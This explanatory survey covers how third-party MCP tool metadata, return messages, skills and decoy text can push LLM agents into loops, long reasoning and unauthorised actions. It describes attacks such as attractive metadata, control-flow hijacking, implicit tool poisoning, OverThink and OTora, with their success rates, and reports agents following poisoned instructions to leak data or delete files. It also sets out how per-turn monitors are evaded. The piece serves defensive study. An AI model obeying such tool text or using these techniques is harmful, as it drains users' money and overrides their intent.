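# How third-party tool descriptions can drive LLM agents into loops and overthinking

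## How an agent chooses and calls third-party tools

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, receives the result and decides what to do next. Most actions are calls to tools, pieces of software that do things such as read a calendar or send an email. The model relies on a tool's name, a description of what the tool does, a schema that lists the arguments it accepts, and the message that comes back after a call, because the model does not normally see the tool's code. For a third-party tool, an outside publisher writes all four.

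That gives the publisher some influence over how long the agent works. A description or return message can lead the model to reason at length unnecessarily or call tools repeatedly, and whoever holds the account with the model provider pays for the extra work. This can happen even if the text is true and the publisher doesn't intend it.

### The loop

Much of today's agent design follows a pattern from 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model alternate between reasoning in words and acting. In their notation, the agent at step *t* has a context

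c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t),

which is the record of everything it has observed (o) and done (a) so far, and it chooses its next action according to a policy π(a_t | c_t). ReAct added a further kind of action, the "thought". A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context and so affects every later choice.

For questions that needed facts from Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. The model itself judged when it knew enough to finish. Yao and colleagues also limited it to seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, after finding that more steps did not help. They reported that, even without an attacker, a frequent failure was the model getting stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

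The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The current revision is dated 2026-07-28. In the release announcement, the project reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The official guide from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project defines three roles in MCP. The host is the application that the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, whether it runs on the user's machine or remotely. A client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers has five clients.

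### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to two servers from different publishers. One offers a calendar tool, `next_event`. The other offers `get_weather`, the sample tool in the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The user asks about the weather in the city where their next meeting is.

1. The host's clients send each server a `tools/list` request, and each server returns its tool definitions. The weather server's definition consists of the name, a one-line description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema with one required argument, the location.
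2. The host merges the two lists into one set and passes the names, descriptions and schemas to the model along with the user's question.
3. The model needs a city before it can ask about weather, so it picks `next_event`. It runs nothing itself. It emits a structured request, which the host intercepts and sends to the calendar server as a `tools/call`.
4. The calendar server returns a short message: 3 p.m., New York. The host appends this to the conversation and calls the model again, with the definitions, the question, the model's own request and the new message all included.
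5. The model requests `get_weather` for New York. The weather server returns 72°F and partly cloudy, and the host appends that too and calls the model a third time.
6. The model writes an answer and requests no tool, so the host ends the loop.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same procedure as a "while" loop in the host's code. As long as the model's response ends in a tool request, the host runs the tool and continues the conversation. This condition does not depend on whether the task is progressing.

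According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude models call a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context. The tool's publisher can influence both conditions. It writes the description, whose wording alone can affect which tool the model chooses, and the return message, which the model uses to judge whether it now has the answer.

The example took two tool calls and three model calls, and the provider charges for the model calls. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. On Anthropic's platform, the charges cover tool names, descriptions and schemas, as well as tool requests and return messages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

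Suppose that, for the weather question, the first model call contains 2,000 tokens, each response is 50 tokens long and each return message adds 100. The three calls then take in 2,000, 2,150 and 2,300 tokens, and the whole exchange costs a little under six cents. An answer without tools, at the same starting size, would have cost 1.8 cents. Caching reduces the cost, since Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text stored from an earlier call, but each further call still costs something, and the model's new output is charged at full price. Six cents is a small amount, but the cost becomes a problem when the loop continues past three calls, particularly as the host sends a longer history each time.

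### What the specification leaves to the host

The official guide limits MCP's scope to the exchange of context. The standard does not cover how an application uses its language model or manages the text it collects. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) therefore makes the host responsible for keeping the full conversation history, combining input from the different servers, and enforcing consent and security policy. Servers receive only the information they need and cannot read the whole conversation.

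The July 2026 revision also made the protocol stateless, so each request carries everything a server needs to process it and MCP itself no longer maintains a session. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the host still assembles the history that the model reads at the next call. Of the three MCP roles, only the host can therefore detect that an agent has repeated the same loop four times. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul more broadly as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

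The specification recommends several safeguards, using "should" rather than "must". A human should be able to deny tool calls, and clients should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, validate results before passing them to the model, set timeouts and keep logs. The requirement most relevant to loops is that servers must limit the rate of tool calls. An honest publisher will want this limit to protect its own machines, but a publisher who wants the agent to keep calling has no reason to set one. A timeout limits only the length of a single call, so an agent can still make forty quick calls. The safeguards on the *Tools* page do not include an execution budget, which is a limit set by the host on the turns, tool calls, tokens, time or money that one task may use. Many hosts impose one, but the developer decides whether to do so.

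### Where outside text reaches the model

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a tool into its metadata, internal logic and return value. The model reads the metadata and the return value but cannot see the internal logic, so it cannot check whether the tool works as described.

The host receives tool metadata (the name, description and schema) at start-up, before any tool has run. In the simple arrangement above, it then includes this metadata in every model call, so a tool can add text to the context and tokens to the bill even if the agent never calls it. Some hosts with many servers avoid this by loading definitions only when they need them. The metadata can also change after installation. A server may change its list of tools and notify subscribed clients, and the host then typically fetches the new list.

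Return messages arrive at run time, and ordinary tools rely on them to advise the model on what to do next, so a host can't safely strip out that advice and treat the messages as plain data. Some messages are meant to prompt a second call. For example, if an agent tries to book a flight for a date in the past, the specification says that the server should return an error explaining the problem and that clients should pass it to the model, which can then correct the date and retry.

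A return message may also come from someone other than the publisher the user approved. Zhang and colleagues study a remote service whose answers have come under an attacker's control while its name, description and address stay the same. An identity check at installation would not reveal the change.

A third way to reach an agent is through a skill, an installable file of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent reads as a procedure. An ordinary public example is ClawHub's *MCP Best Practices*, which is for people who build MCP servers. Its description lists when the agent should use it, and a user can install it with one command. A skill can give the model ordered steps for an entire job, whereas a tool description covers what a tool can do. Zhang and colleagues cite the Clawdrain experiment, in which a doctored skill raised token use six- to sevenfold.

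Who writes all this? Often nobody the user has heard of. Zhao and colleagues put the number of public MCP servers at more than 16,000 by August 2025 and found that community developers, as opposed to large service providers, had written the vast majority. Anyone can publish a server through general platforms such as GitHub and npm, and at the time of their study the specialised catalogues had no robust auditing either. Such a catalogue is a tool registry. (The same term also covers the set of tools loaded for one agent, both in the MCP guide and in some of the research.)

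The user or company that runs the agent chooses the host, installs the tools, and usually pays the model provider. The tool's publisher pays to host a remote server, if there is one, but not for the text the model reads and writes. Each sentence in a tool description therefore adds a small recurring charge for whoever runs the agent, plus the cost of whatever it leads the model to do.

### Long answers and long loops

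*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of wasted work. Token-level overthinking is needlessly long reasoning or output within a single model response. Structural overthinking comes from the number and order of tool calls, even though each call looks reasonable by itself.

Either problem can occur when the agent answers the weather question. Token-level overthinking would occur if the weather server's message included a page of caveats about how stations measure temperature, and the model wrote four pages weighing them before it answered. The agent would still make two tool calls and three model calls, and the unnecessary tokens would all be in one response.

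Now suppose the message is short but recommends a fresh reading whenever the last one is more than a few seconds old. By the time the model has read the message, the reading is that old, so the model calls `get_weather` again, gets a similar message and calls again. It never writes more than a line or two, and each call on its own looks like a careful check that the information is current. The overthinking is structural because it lies in the repeated calls. Lee and colleagues define this kind of path as a cycle, in which text from a tool prompts another call and the resulting chain comes back to a tool already called. Here the tool leads straight back to itself, but a cycle can also pass through several tools.

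Loops and overthinking call for different limits. A cap on the length of each response would cut off the four pages about weather stations but would not stop the repeated readings, because every response in that loop is already short. A cap on the number of tool calls would end the loop but would not shorten the four pages. Text from a tool can also cause both problems in the same run.

Repeated calls can be necessary, however. An agent that reads forty pages of search results calls the same tool forty times, and it may need every page. To distinguish this from the weather loop, a monitor has to check whether new calls bring the agent closer to finishing, which is harder to measure than the number of tokens or calls.

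### Attacks on the bill

Deliberately causing this kind of waste is a denial-of-wallet attack, which harms the victim by running up their computing bill. Zhang and colleagues take the idea, which predates LLM agents, from work by Kelly et al. on serverless computing, a form of cloud service. Customers of such services pay for what they use, so an attacker can drain their money by forcing them to use more. In general, the attacker spends little to trigger work that the victim pays for. If the victim has set a budget, the attack may instead use it up and stop the task before it is done, so the victim loses service as well as money.

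Other attacks through tools seek data or access, and succeed when the agent discloses something or takes an action that nobody authorised. Lee and colleagues cite demonstrations in which manipulated tool metadata led an agent to leak private WhatsApp chat histories. The taxonomy of Zhao and colleagues also includes servers that run malicious code on the user's machine or collect more information than they need. An attacker who wants only to run up a bill needs no secrets or special permissions, and the agent can stay on the user's task and may even complete it correctly.

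Denial-of-wallet attacks differ from data theft more in purpose than in technique. Zhang and colleagues note that a denial-of-wallet attack may well use indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside text steer the model, and that data thieves use the same method. They also mention a borderline case, LeechHijack, where a tool's return messages make the agent do extra work the user never authorised.

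The difference in purpose affects which defences apply. Confirmation prompts for sensitive operations can stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger. They don't stop an agent from looking up the weather forty times, because a weather lookup is not a sensitive operation, however often it is repeated.

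## Descriptions written to be chosen

A tool that would send an agent into a loop does no harm if the agent ignores it. Its average cost per task is roughly p × L, where p is the probability that the agent calls the tool or obeys its description, and L is the extra spending that follows. Most researchers who have measured p were worried about stolen data or unfair competition between tool providers. They didn't record token use or spending, so their results help estimate p but not L.

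The wording of a tool's description can raise p in three ways. It can make the agent prefer the tool to another that does the same job. It can make the agent call the tool before or after every other tool, whether or not the task needs it. It can also change how the agent uses other tools, even though the agent never calls the tool being described.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took requests that one tool could answer and gave the model two copies of that tool, editing the description of only one. They ran every pair in both orders because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. It got 81.0% of the requests right overall, so it must have called both copies in about one case in eight, a small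 waste even without edited descriptions.

When a single sentence asserting the tool's superiority was added to its description, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar ratio. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models. The reasoning model o4-mini used the copy with the assertive description in 87.2% of cases and never used the original. Adding famous names or longer text increased use much less, and hardly at all with Qwen. GPT-4.1 still answered about as many requests correctly as before, so a user would not have noticed a problem.

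Real tools differ in more than one sentence. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools and put 100 requests to each group, with every tool taking a turn at the top of the list. They measured bias as the distance from an even split,

δ = ½ Σ |P_i − 1/K|,

where P_i is the share of requests that went to tool i and K is the number of tools. This is the fraction of choices that would have to move to make the split even. Averaging the bias towards particular tools with the bias towards list positions gave between 0.25 and 0.38 for the seven models.

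The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. Promotional wording had little consistent effect, which seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues. The study designs probably explain the difference. Blankenstein and colleagues looked for correlations across 50 tools that differed in many respects at once, and their linear model explained less than 40% of the variation. Faghih and colleagues held everything else fixed and chose sentences meant to persuade, as an attacker can.

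The newest of these experiments, from August and September 2026, is by Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sets of tools that differed in exactly one field. To separate the pull of the wording from that of list position, they fitted

Pr(tool i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j),

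where x_i is 1 if tool i carries the variant under test and 0 otherwise, β is the strength of the variant, and γ_i is the strength of position i. The schema mattered most. Its median effect was 3.82, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 46, against 1.48 for the server's name, or about fourfold. In one comparison, renaming an email tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut its share to between 1% and 10%, apparently because the new name suggests an identifier and the user had supplied an address. Descriptions that explained the parameters also helped, while tool names rarely mattered.

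When two order-placing tools differed only in name, all five models chose the first one listed at least 92% of the time. But when the task required sending a copy of an email to a second recipient, and only one email tool had a field for that, every model chose that tool regardless of its position in the list. Persuasive descriptions can therefore influence the choice most when several tools fit equally well. Such overlap is common, and Li, Qiao and Gao found 169 tools called `send_email` in public registries.

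Blankenstein and colleagues suggest using a smaller model to filter the list down to tools that can do the job, then picking one of those at random. In their test, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, and it kept 89% of all the suitable tools. Promotional descriptions then no longer give a tool an advantage. But a looping tool that can do the job would still pass the filter, and if four harmless tools also passed, it would receive a fifth of the requests.

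### The Attractive Metadata Attack

*Attractive Metadata Attack*, a NeurIPS paper by Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), studies what happens when an attacker systematically adjusts a tool's metadata. The attacker can publish a tool on an open platform and writes its name, description and schema, but cannot see the model's internals, the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the platform's full list of tools.

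The attacker has a language model draft a batch of candidate metadata, then measures how often a simulated agent picks each candidate over ordinary tools on a fixed set of sample requests. The model bases the next batch on the most successful candidates. The resulting metadata is valid and contains no command to the agent, which is why Mo and colleagues distinguish the attack from prompt injection.

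The tests used ReAct-style agents in ten simulated jobs, from IT operations to portfolio management. The attacker knew the agent's field of work and usual tools in some runs and neither in others. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent called the attacker's tool.

| Model | Field unknown | Field known | Known, user's request rewritten | Known, warning in system prompt | Known, tools reached through MCP |
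|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1 | 95.6 | 90.5 | 89.0 | 84.5 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 76.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 39.0 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 94.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 81.1 |

An attacker can get much of this effect without repeated trials. When Mo and colleagues simply prompted a language model to write attractive metadata, agents called the tool in 72% to 90% of attempts where the attacker knew the field. Repeated trials added 4 to 12 percentage points. They helped more when the attacker knew little, raising the rate for GPT-4o-mini from 7% to 23%.

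Neither defence did much. Rewriting the user's request can remove instructions slipped into it, but here the persuasive text is in the tool's metadata, which the rewriting doesn't change. The warning told the agent to reject tools that looked adversarial or anomalous, but a tool that merely sounds useful shows few signs of being either. The warning lowered the rate by at most 7 points when the attacker knew the field and by 6 to 22 points when the attacker did not.

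Mo and colleagues measured the leakage of invented personal details and did not count calls or tokens. But the agent picks a tool before seeing what it does, so it should choose a looping tool with the same metadata for the first call about as often. Whether it calls the tool again depends on what the tool returns.

### A tool that follows every other tool

A description can also get a tool called when the tool isn't competing for any particular job. Zhao and colleagues describe a malicious tool whose name and description convince the model that it must call the tool after every other one and pass it each result for a supposed security check, even if the user's task needs no check. They call this control-flow hijacking because the description changes the order of the agent's actions.

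In the earlier weather example, adding a check after the calendar lookup and another after the forecast raises the agent's tool calls from two to four and its model calls from three to five. The model also has to write out each result again as an argument, which is billed at the higher output price. On the same assumptions as before, the bill rises from a little under six cents to about eleven. The checks do not create a loop like those of Lee and colleagues, because the number of checks depends on the number of ordinary calls.

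Zhao and colleagues built one demonstration server for poisoned tool metadata and ran it 15 times on each of ten combinations of host and model. The attack succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average. Their category of poisoned metadata also includes exaggerated claims, excessive requests for information and impersonation of other tools, so this figure is not a success rate for the security check alone.

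The attack's success against GPT-4o depended on the host. It worked every time in fast-agent, an open-source framework with a one-line system prompt, and never in the code editor Cursor. When Zhao and colleagues put Cursor's system prompt into fast-agent, the success rate dropped from 100% to 6.7%, or one trial in 15. But the prompt doesn't protect every model, since the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time against the three other models they tested in Cursor.

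Their taxonomy includes some attacks that raise costs. One abuses sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the user's model, so that the user pays for the server's work. Others flood the client with messages or oversized output. The experiments recorded whether attacks succeeded, but not how much they cost.

### Tool poisoning without a call

The term "tool poisoning" comes from the security company Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025, which warned that text in MCP tools could lead models to leak sensitive data or take unauthorised actions. Invariant also produced the WhatsApp demonstration mentioned earlier, and released a scanner for poisoned tools within two weeks of the notification. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a related problem, in which a malicious server interferes with calls to a trusted server connected to the same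 agent.

The model reads all the tool descriptions together, so one publisher's description can change how the model uses another publisher's tools, even if the model never calls the tool being described. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this implicit tool poisoning in *MCP-ITP*. In their example, the user asks to read a file, and a poisoned description leads the agent to use a legitimate file-writing tool to alter a security key. *MindGuard* (2025) also describes a subtler variant, in which the agent calls the correct tool with arguments the attacker has influenced.

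Li, Wang and colleagues measured the effect with MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. It has 1,497 malicious test cases, 548 of them implicit. They compared the benchmark's hand-written descriptions with ones they had refined automatically, in 12 agent settings. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the legitimate tool the attacker intended.

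Success rates for the hand-written descriptions ranged from 4.3% on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off to 66.0% on DeepSeek-R1. Refinement raised the rate by more than ten percentage points in eight of the 12 settings. The highest rate after refinement was 84.2%, on GPT-3.5-turbo, up from 48.2%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose only from 46.0% to 47.6%. In most failures, the agent used the tool it would have used anyway.

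Reasoning made models more likely to obey the descriptions, apparently because a model that thinks longer about its instructions also gives more weight to false ones. Qwen3-32B obeyed the refined descriptions in 28.8% of cases with reasoning off and 69.9% with it on. For the hand-written descriptions, the rates were 9.5% and 45.1%. Each setting had only one run, but the gap is wide and appears at all three Qwen3 sizes.

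These experiments, too, measured unauthorised actions rather than cost. The mechanism would still suit a denial-of-wallet attack, because a tool's description could tell the agent to make extra calls to legitimate tools. The host's log would then show many calls to a reputable weather service, for example, and none to the tool whose description caused them.

### Agents that notice afterwards

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned descriptions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could inspect what the agent had done. Their 32 cases cover six kinds of harm, including running commands, leaking information and deleting files. They ran each case five times on each of eight models from 2024 and 2025. They counted an attack as successful if it left physical evidence, such as a changed file or a server log entry.

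Success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o, while the agents completed more than 90% of the users' own requests. Instructions added to a familiar tool worked more often (95.2%) than those in a newly introduced one (82.8%). The exact rates deserve some caution because they don't fit the number of runs. Five of the six categories include a reported rate of 98%, which requires at least 40 runs. Those five alone would need at least 200 runs per model, but each model had 160. The broad finding that most of these models usually followed the instructions does not depend on the exact rates.

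Liu and colleagues also put a filter based on LlamaGuard, a model for detecting unsafe content, in front of two of the agents. The rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They interpret the rise as the filter interfering with the model's own caution, although a change of under two points could easily be chance. Evidence on defences is also incomplete in the wider field. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard in the literature, of which only 278 had been directly assessed.

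Liu and colleagues also found a more hopeful pattern in the logs of DeepSeek and Claude models. Some agents carried out the poisoned instruction, saw that the outcome conflicted with the user's goal, and began to undo the damage, for instance by restoring a deleted file. Liu and colleagues call this reactive self-correction and propose building defences on it. They give examples of the behaviour but don't report how often it occurs.

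Self-correction helps much less against an attack that runs up token costs. An agent cannot recover used tokens the way it can restore a file, and working out what went wrong takes more model calls. Self-correction would save money only if the agent recognised the waste early and stopped. An agent in a loop may see no reason to stop, because no file is missing and each result looks like an ordinary answer.

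## Text that lengthens the model's reasoning in a single step

The experiments on tool choice measured p but not L, the extra spending once an agent has called a tool or obeyed its description. One way to raise L is token-level overthinking, in which a web page, a return message or a skill leads the model to reason at length, even if the agent makes no extra calls.

### Sponge examples

The idea is older than LLM agents. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) observed that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size, and they searched for the inputs that needed the most. Translation models were a good target because they produce output token by token until they generate an end marker, so the input affects how many times the network has to run. Spelling also matters, since one wrong letter in "Athazagoraphobia"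 raises its token count from four to seven.

Sponge examples often raised the energy use and delay of language models about thirtyfold. Image classifiers do nearly the same computation for every picture, so their energy use rose by only 1% to 3%. On Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Limiting the number of requests does little against such inputs, because each request takes more computation. Shumailov and colleagues suggested measuring how much energy or time ordinary inputs take and stopping any run that exceeds a threshold.

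Reasoning models give attackers more to exploit because they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning depends on the problem. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) concludes that inputs can therefore trigger a far wider range of work than they could in earlier systems.

### OverThink

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to text that a model retrieves while answering a user's question. The attacker controls a source the application will read, such as a web page, and adds a decoy, which is a self-contained problem, harmless in itself, with a pretext for solving it first. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual.

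In their notation, R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens the model generates for question q when it has read outside text z. The attacker wants an altered text z* for which

R(q, z*) ≫ R(q, z),

while the answer stays about the same. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users the raw reasoning but do charge for it, so the user sees a normal answer and the extra cost appears only on the bill. If the user has a flat-rate subscription, the company running the application pays.

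Models can use more reasoning tokens on problems that people find easier. Across three models, a Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo.

The main experiment used one general-purpose decoy on nine models, all from 2025 or shortly before. FreshQA supplied factual questions with long Wikipedia pages, SQuAD supplied questions about short Wikipedia passages, and MuSR supplied stories, including murder mysteries, that need several steps of inference. The table gives average reasoning tokens without and with the decoy for six of the models. The figure in brackets is the amplification factor, which is token use with the decoy divided by token use without it.

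| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 (4×) | 140 → 4,900 (35×) | 650 → 4,920 (8×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
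| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |

The widely quoted factor of 46 depends as much on SQuAD as on the attack. With the decoy present, o1 used between 7,000 and 8,000 reasoning tokens regardless of the question. The factor is highest on SQuAD because those questions normally need almost no reasoning. At the Claude Fable 5.2 output price used earlier, 7,000 extra tokens would cost 28 cents.

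A decoy written to fit the surrounding page and then refined by automated search lengthened reasoning more. On FreshQA, it raised GPT-5's reasoning from about 560 tokens to 15,500, with no change in accuracy.

Accuracy on the two factual datasets changed by five points or less for every model except Grok, which lost ten points on SQuAD. On the murder mysteries, eight of the nine models did worse with the decoy, by between 2 and 14 points. The samples are small, but the changes on the mysteries were mostly losses, so it is fair to say that answers stay correct for simple look-ups, but less so for questions that already need careful reasoning.

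### Defences against decoys

Kumar and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on MuSR. Three commercial or open-source guardrails, including Llama Guard, flagged nothing, because they check for policy violations and familiar signs of injected instructions, and a maths puzzle contains neither.

In the second defence, GPT-4o removed text that was irrelevant to the question. With the general-purpose decoy, reasoning stayed at about six times normal and accuracy fell to zero. With the decoy written to fit the page, the filter eliminated the extra reasoning but also removed facts the model needed, and accuracy fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked better, reducing reasoning to between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, with accuracy at 40% to 50%.

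These accuracy figures are unreliable. In the same test, the attack without a defense appears to raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, which probably means the sample was very small. The guardrail result is more credible.

Asking the model to think less reduces the number of reasoning tokens but not the proportion wasted. The decoy raised o1's reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940 at low effort, and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. Kumar and colleagues also propose limiting reasoning based on the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside text. They didn't test this, but the attacker doesn't write the question and so shouldn't be able to influence the limit.

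### Coding agents and newer models

A 2026 revision of *OverThink* tests an attack closer to third-party tools. Kumar and colleagues placed decoys in skills, README files and source code, then gave the files to three coding agents building small programs such as a blackjack game. Every program passed its tests, but the agents used more reasoning tokens. The poisoned skills had the largest effect, increasing reasoning tokens 4.3-fold in Codex running GPT-5.4, 2.8-fold in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6.

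Counting only reasoning tokens understates the extra output. Claude Code's non-reasoning output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500 because agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the decoy. An agent that can run code may try to solve a distracting problem by writing a program.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 generated 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. But they report no figure for Fable 5 without the attack, so it may reason more about everything. The OpenAI results are mixed, with GPT-5 using more tokens than o3-mini on FreshQA but fewer on SQuAD. The safer conclusion is that the attack still works on newer models and that each wasted token can cost more, since Kumar and colleagues list Fable 5's output price as $50 per million tokens.

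In an experiment that wasn't an attack, *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) required GPT-5.6 Sol to write its working into a scratchpad tool. When the tool's description included a request for more thorough deliberation, the model wrote substantially more, and its results on a set of maths problems rose from roughly its usual low-effort level to roughly its medium-effort level. A hostile publisher could presumably request the same thoroughness where the task doesn't need it.

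In some attacks on reasoning models, such as *ReasoningBomb* (2026), the attacker writes the user's prompt. A tool's publisher normally does not control that prompt, so these attacks fall outside this threat.

### OTora

In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack on agents that work over many turns. They call the result reasoning-level denial of service, in which the agent still does the job correctly but so slowly or expensively that it may exceed its time or cost limits.

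The attack has two stages. First, a short piece of text in something the agent reads leads it to open a page the attacker controls. The page then supplies a long reasoning problem together with standing instructions about how to reason from then on. The host keeps the page's text in the conversation history, so those instructions reach the model again at every later turn. Li, Mu and colleagues therefore average the inflation over the rest of the task,

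S = 1/(T − τ + 1) · Σ RTI_t, for t = τ to T,

where τ is the turn at which the agent reads the page, T is the last turn, and RTI_t is the reasoning-token inflation at turn t.

The tests covered shopping, email and operating-system agents, with 50 tasks per setting. With LLaMA-3.1-70B, the shopping agent's average time rose from 30 to 325 seconds, and its reasoning tokens increased 9.7-fold. Results were similar with GPT-OSS-120B, while the increase with GPT-3.5-Turbo was about fivefold. Accuracy barely changed, although a test with 50 tasks could miss a drop of several percentage points.

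Those factors apply once the agent has fallen for the attack. When the attacker had full access to the model's internals, both stages succeeded in an estimated 87% of attempts on the LLaMA shopping agent, compared with an estimated 48% for GPT-3.5-Turbo with only ordinary API access. The attacker also had to tune the text for each task. Finding a trigger for the GPT-3.5 shopping agent cost nearly $10 in API fees, and the search for the second stage used about 19 million more tokens. When the attacker reused a trigger on other tasks, success fell to 19%. For the victim's costs to exceed the attacker's, many agents would need to read the same text.

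Most of the models are also old by late-2026 standards, and the token counts cover only the agent's visible reasoning. *OTora* is better evidence for the mechanism, in which an instruction persists through the history, than for how today's agents would respond.

Its defence tests are more informative than those for *OverThink*. One defence scored each fetched page for relevance and discarded low scorers. At a fairly strict setting it reduced the attack's success from 87% to 48%, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 95% to 64%. The other stopped the agent whenever its reasoning in one turn exceeded

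μ + cσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in normal use and c sets the strictness. With c = 1.5, the attack succeeded 58% of the time and the monitor wrongly stopped 28% of ordinary tasks. The attacks that got through still inflated reasoning 9.2-fold. They could do so because the extra work was spread over many turns, and the monitor looked at one turn at a time.

### Overthinking without an attacker

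Models also overthink without text designed to make them do so. *Towards Structural Understanding of LLM Overthinking* (2026), from Google DeepMind, notes that they often reason at length about simple queries without becoming more accurate.

In agents the problem can take a different form. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, describe a "reasoning-action dilemma" in which an agent can, at each step, either act and observe the result or reason about what would probably happen. They define overthinking as relying too much on such reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback. An agent that overthinks may plan at length without acting, issue several dependent actions without waiting for results, or stop because of an outcome it has predicted but not checked.

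In one study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 read records of agents attempting real software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and scored each from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the repair had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the records by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's. Across 19 models and about 4,000 records, reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 16 points lower for the others.

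That relationship doesn't establish that overthinking causes failure, because smaller models tended to have higher overthinking scores and would likely repair less software anyway. The score was also useful for choosing between attempts. Running o1 twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower score solved 27.3% of the problems for $800, while a single high-effort run solved 29.1% for $1,400.

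An agent can score badly for overthinking while using few tokens, because the score doesn't measure length. At low effort, o1 scored slightly worse (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), despite having fewer tokens to reason with. An agent that overthinks this way can fail because it never checked its work, whereas an agent distracted by a decoy uses many tokens and usually succeeds. A monitor that looks for failed tasks could catch the first and miss the second. Encouraging agents to act sooner and check more often may help the first, but it doesn't protect against a tool that keeps prompting more checks.

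### The limit on one response

However persuasive the decoy, one response can only get so long. A host can set a maximum number of tokens, M, for each response, and reasoning counts towards it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, who use *OverThink* as a baseline, put the difference between single-response and repeated-call attacks as a pair of bounds:

one response: output ≤ M
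n responses: output ≤ nM

In the tests, M was 16,384 tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, a response of that length costs about 66 cents, and twenty would cost about $13, excluding input charges.

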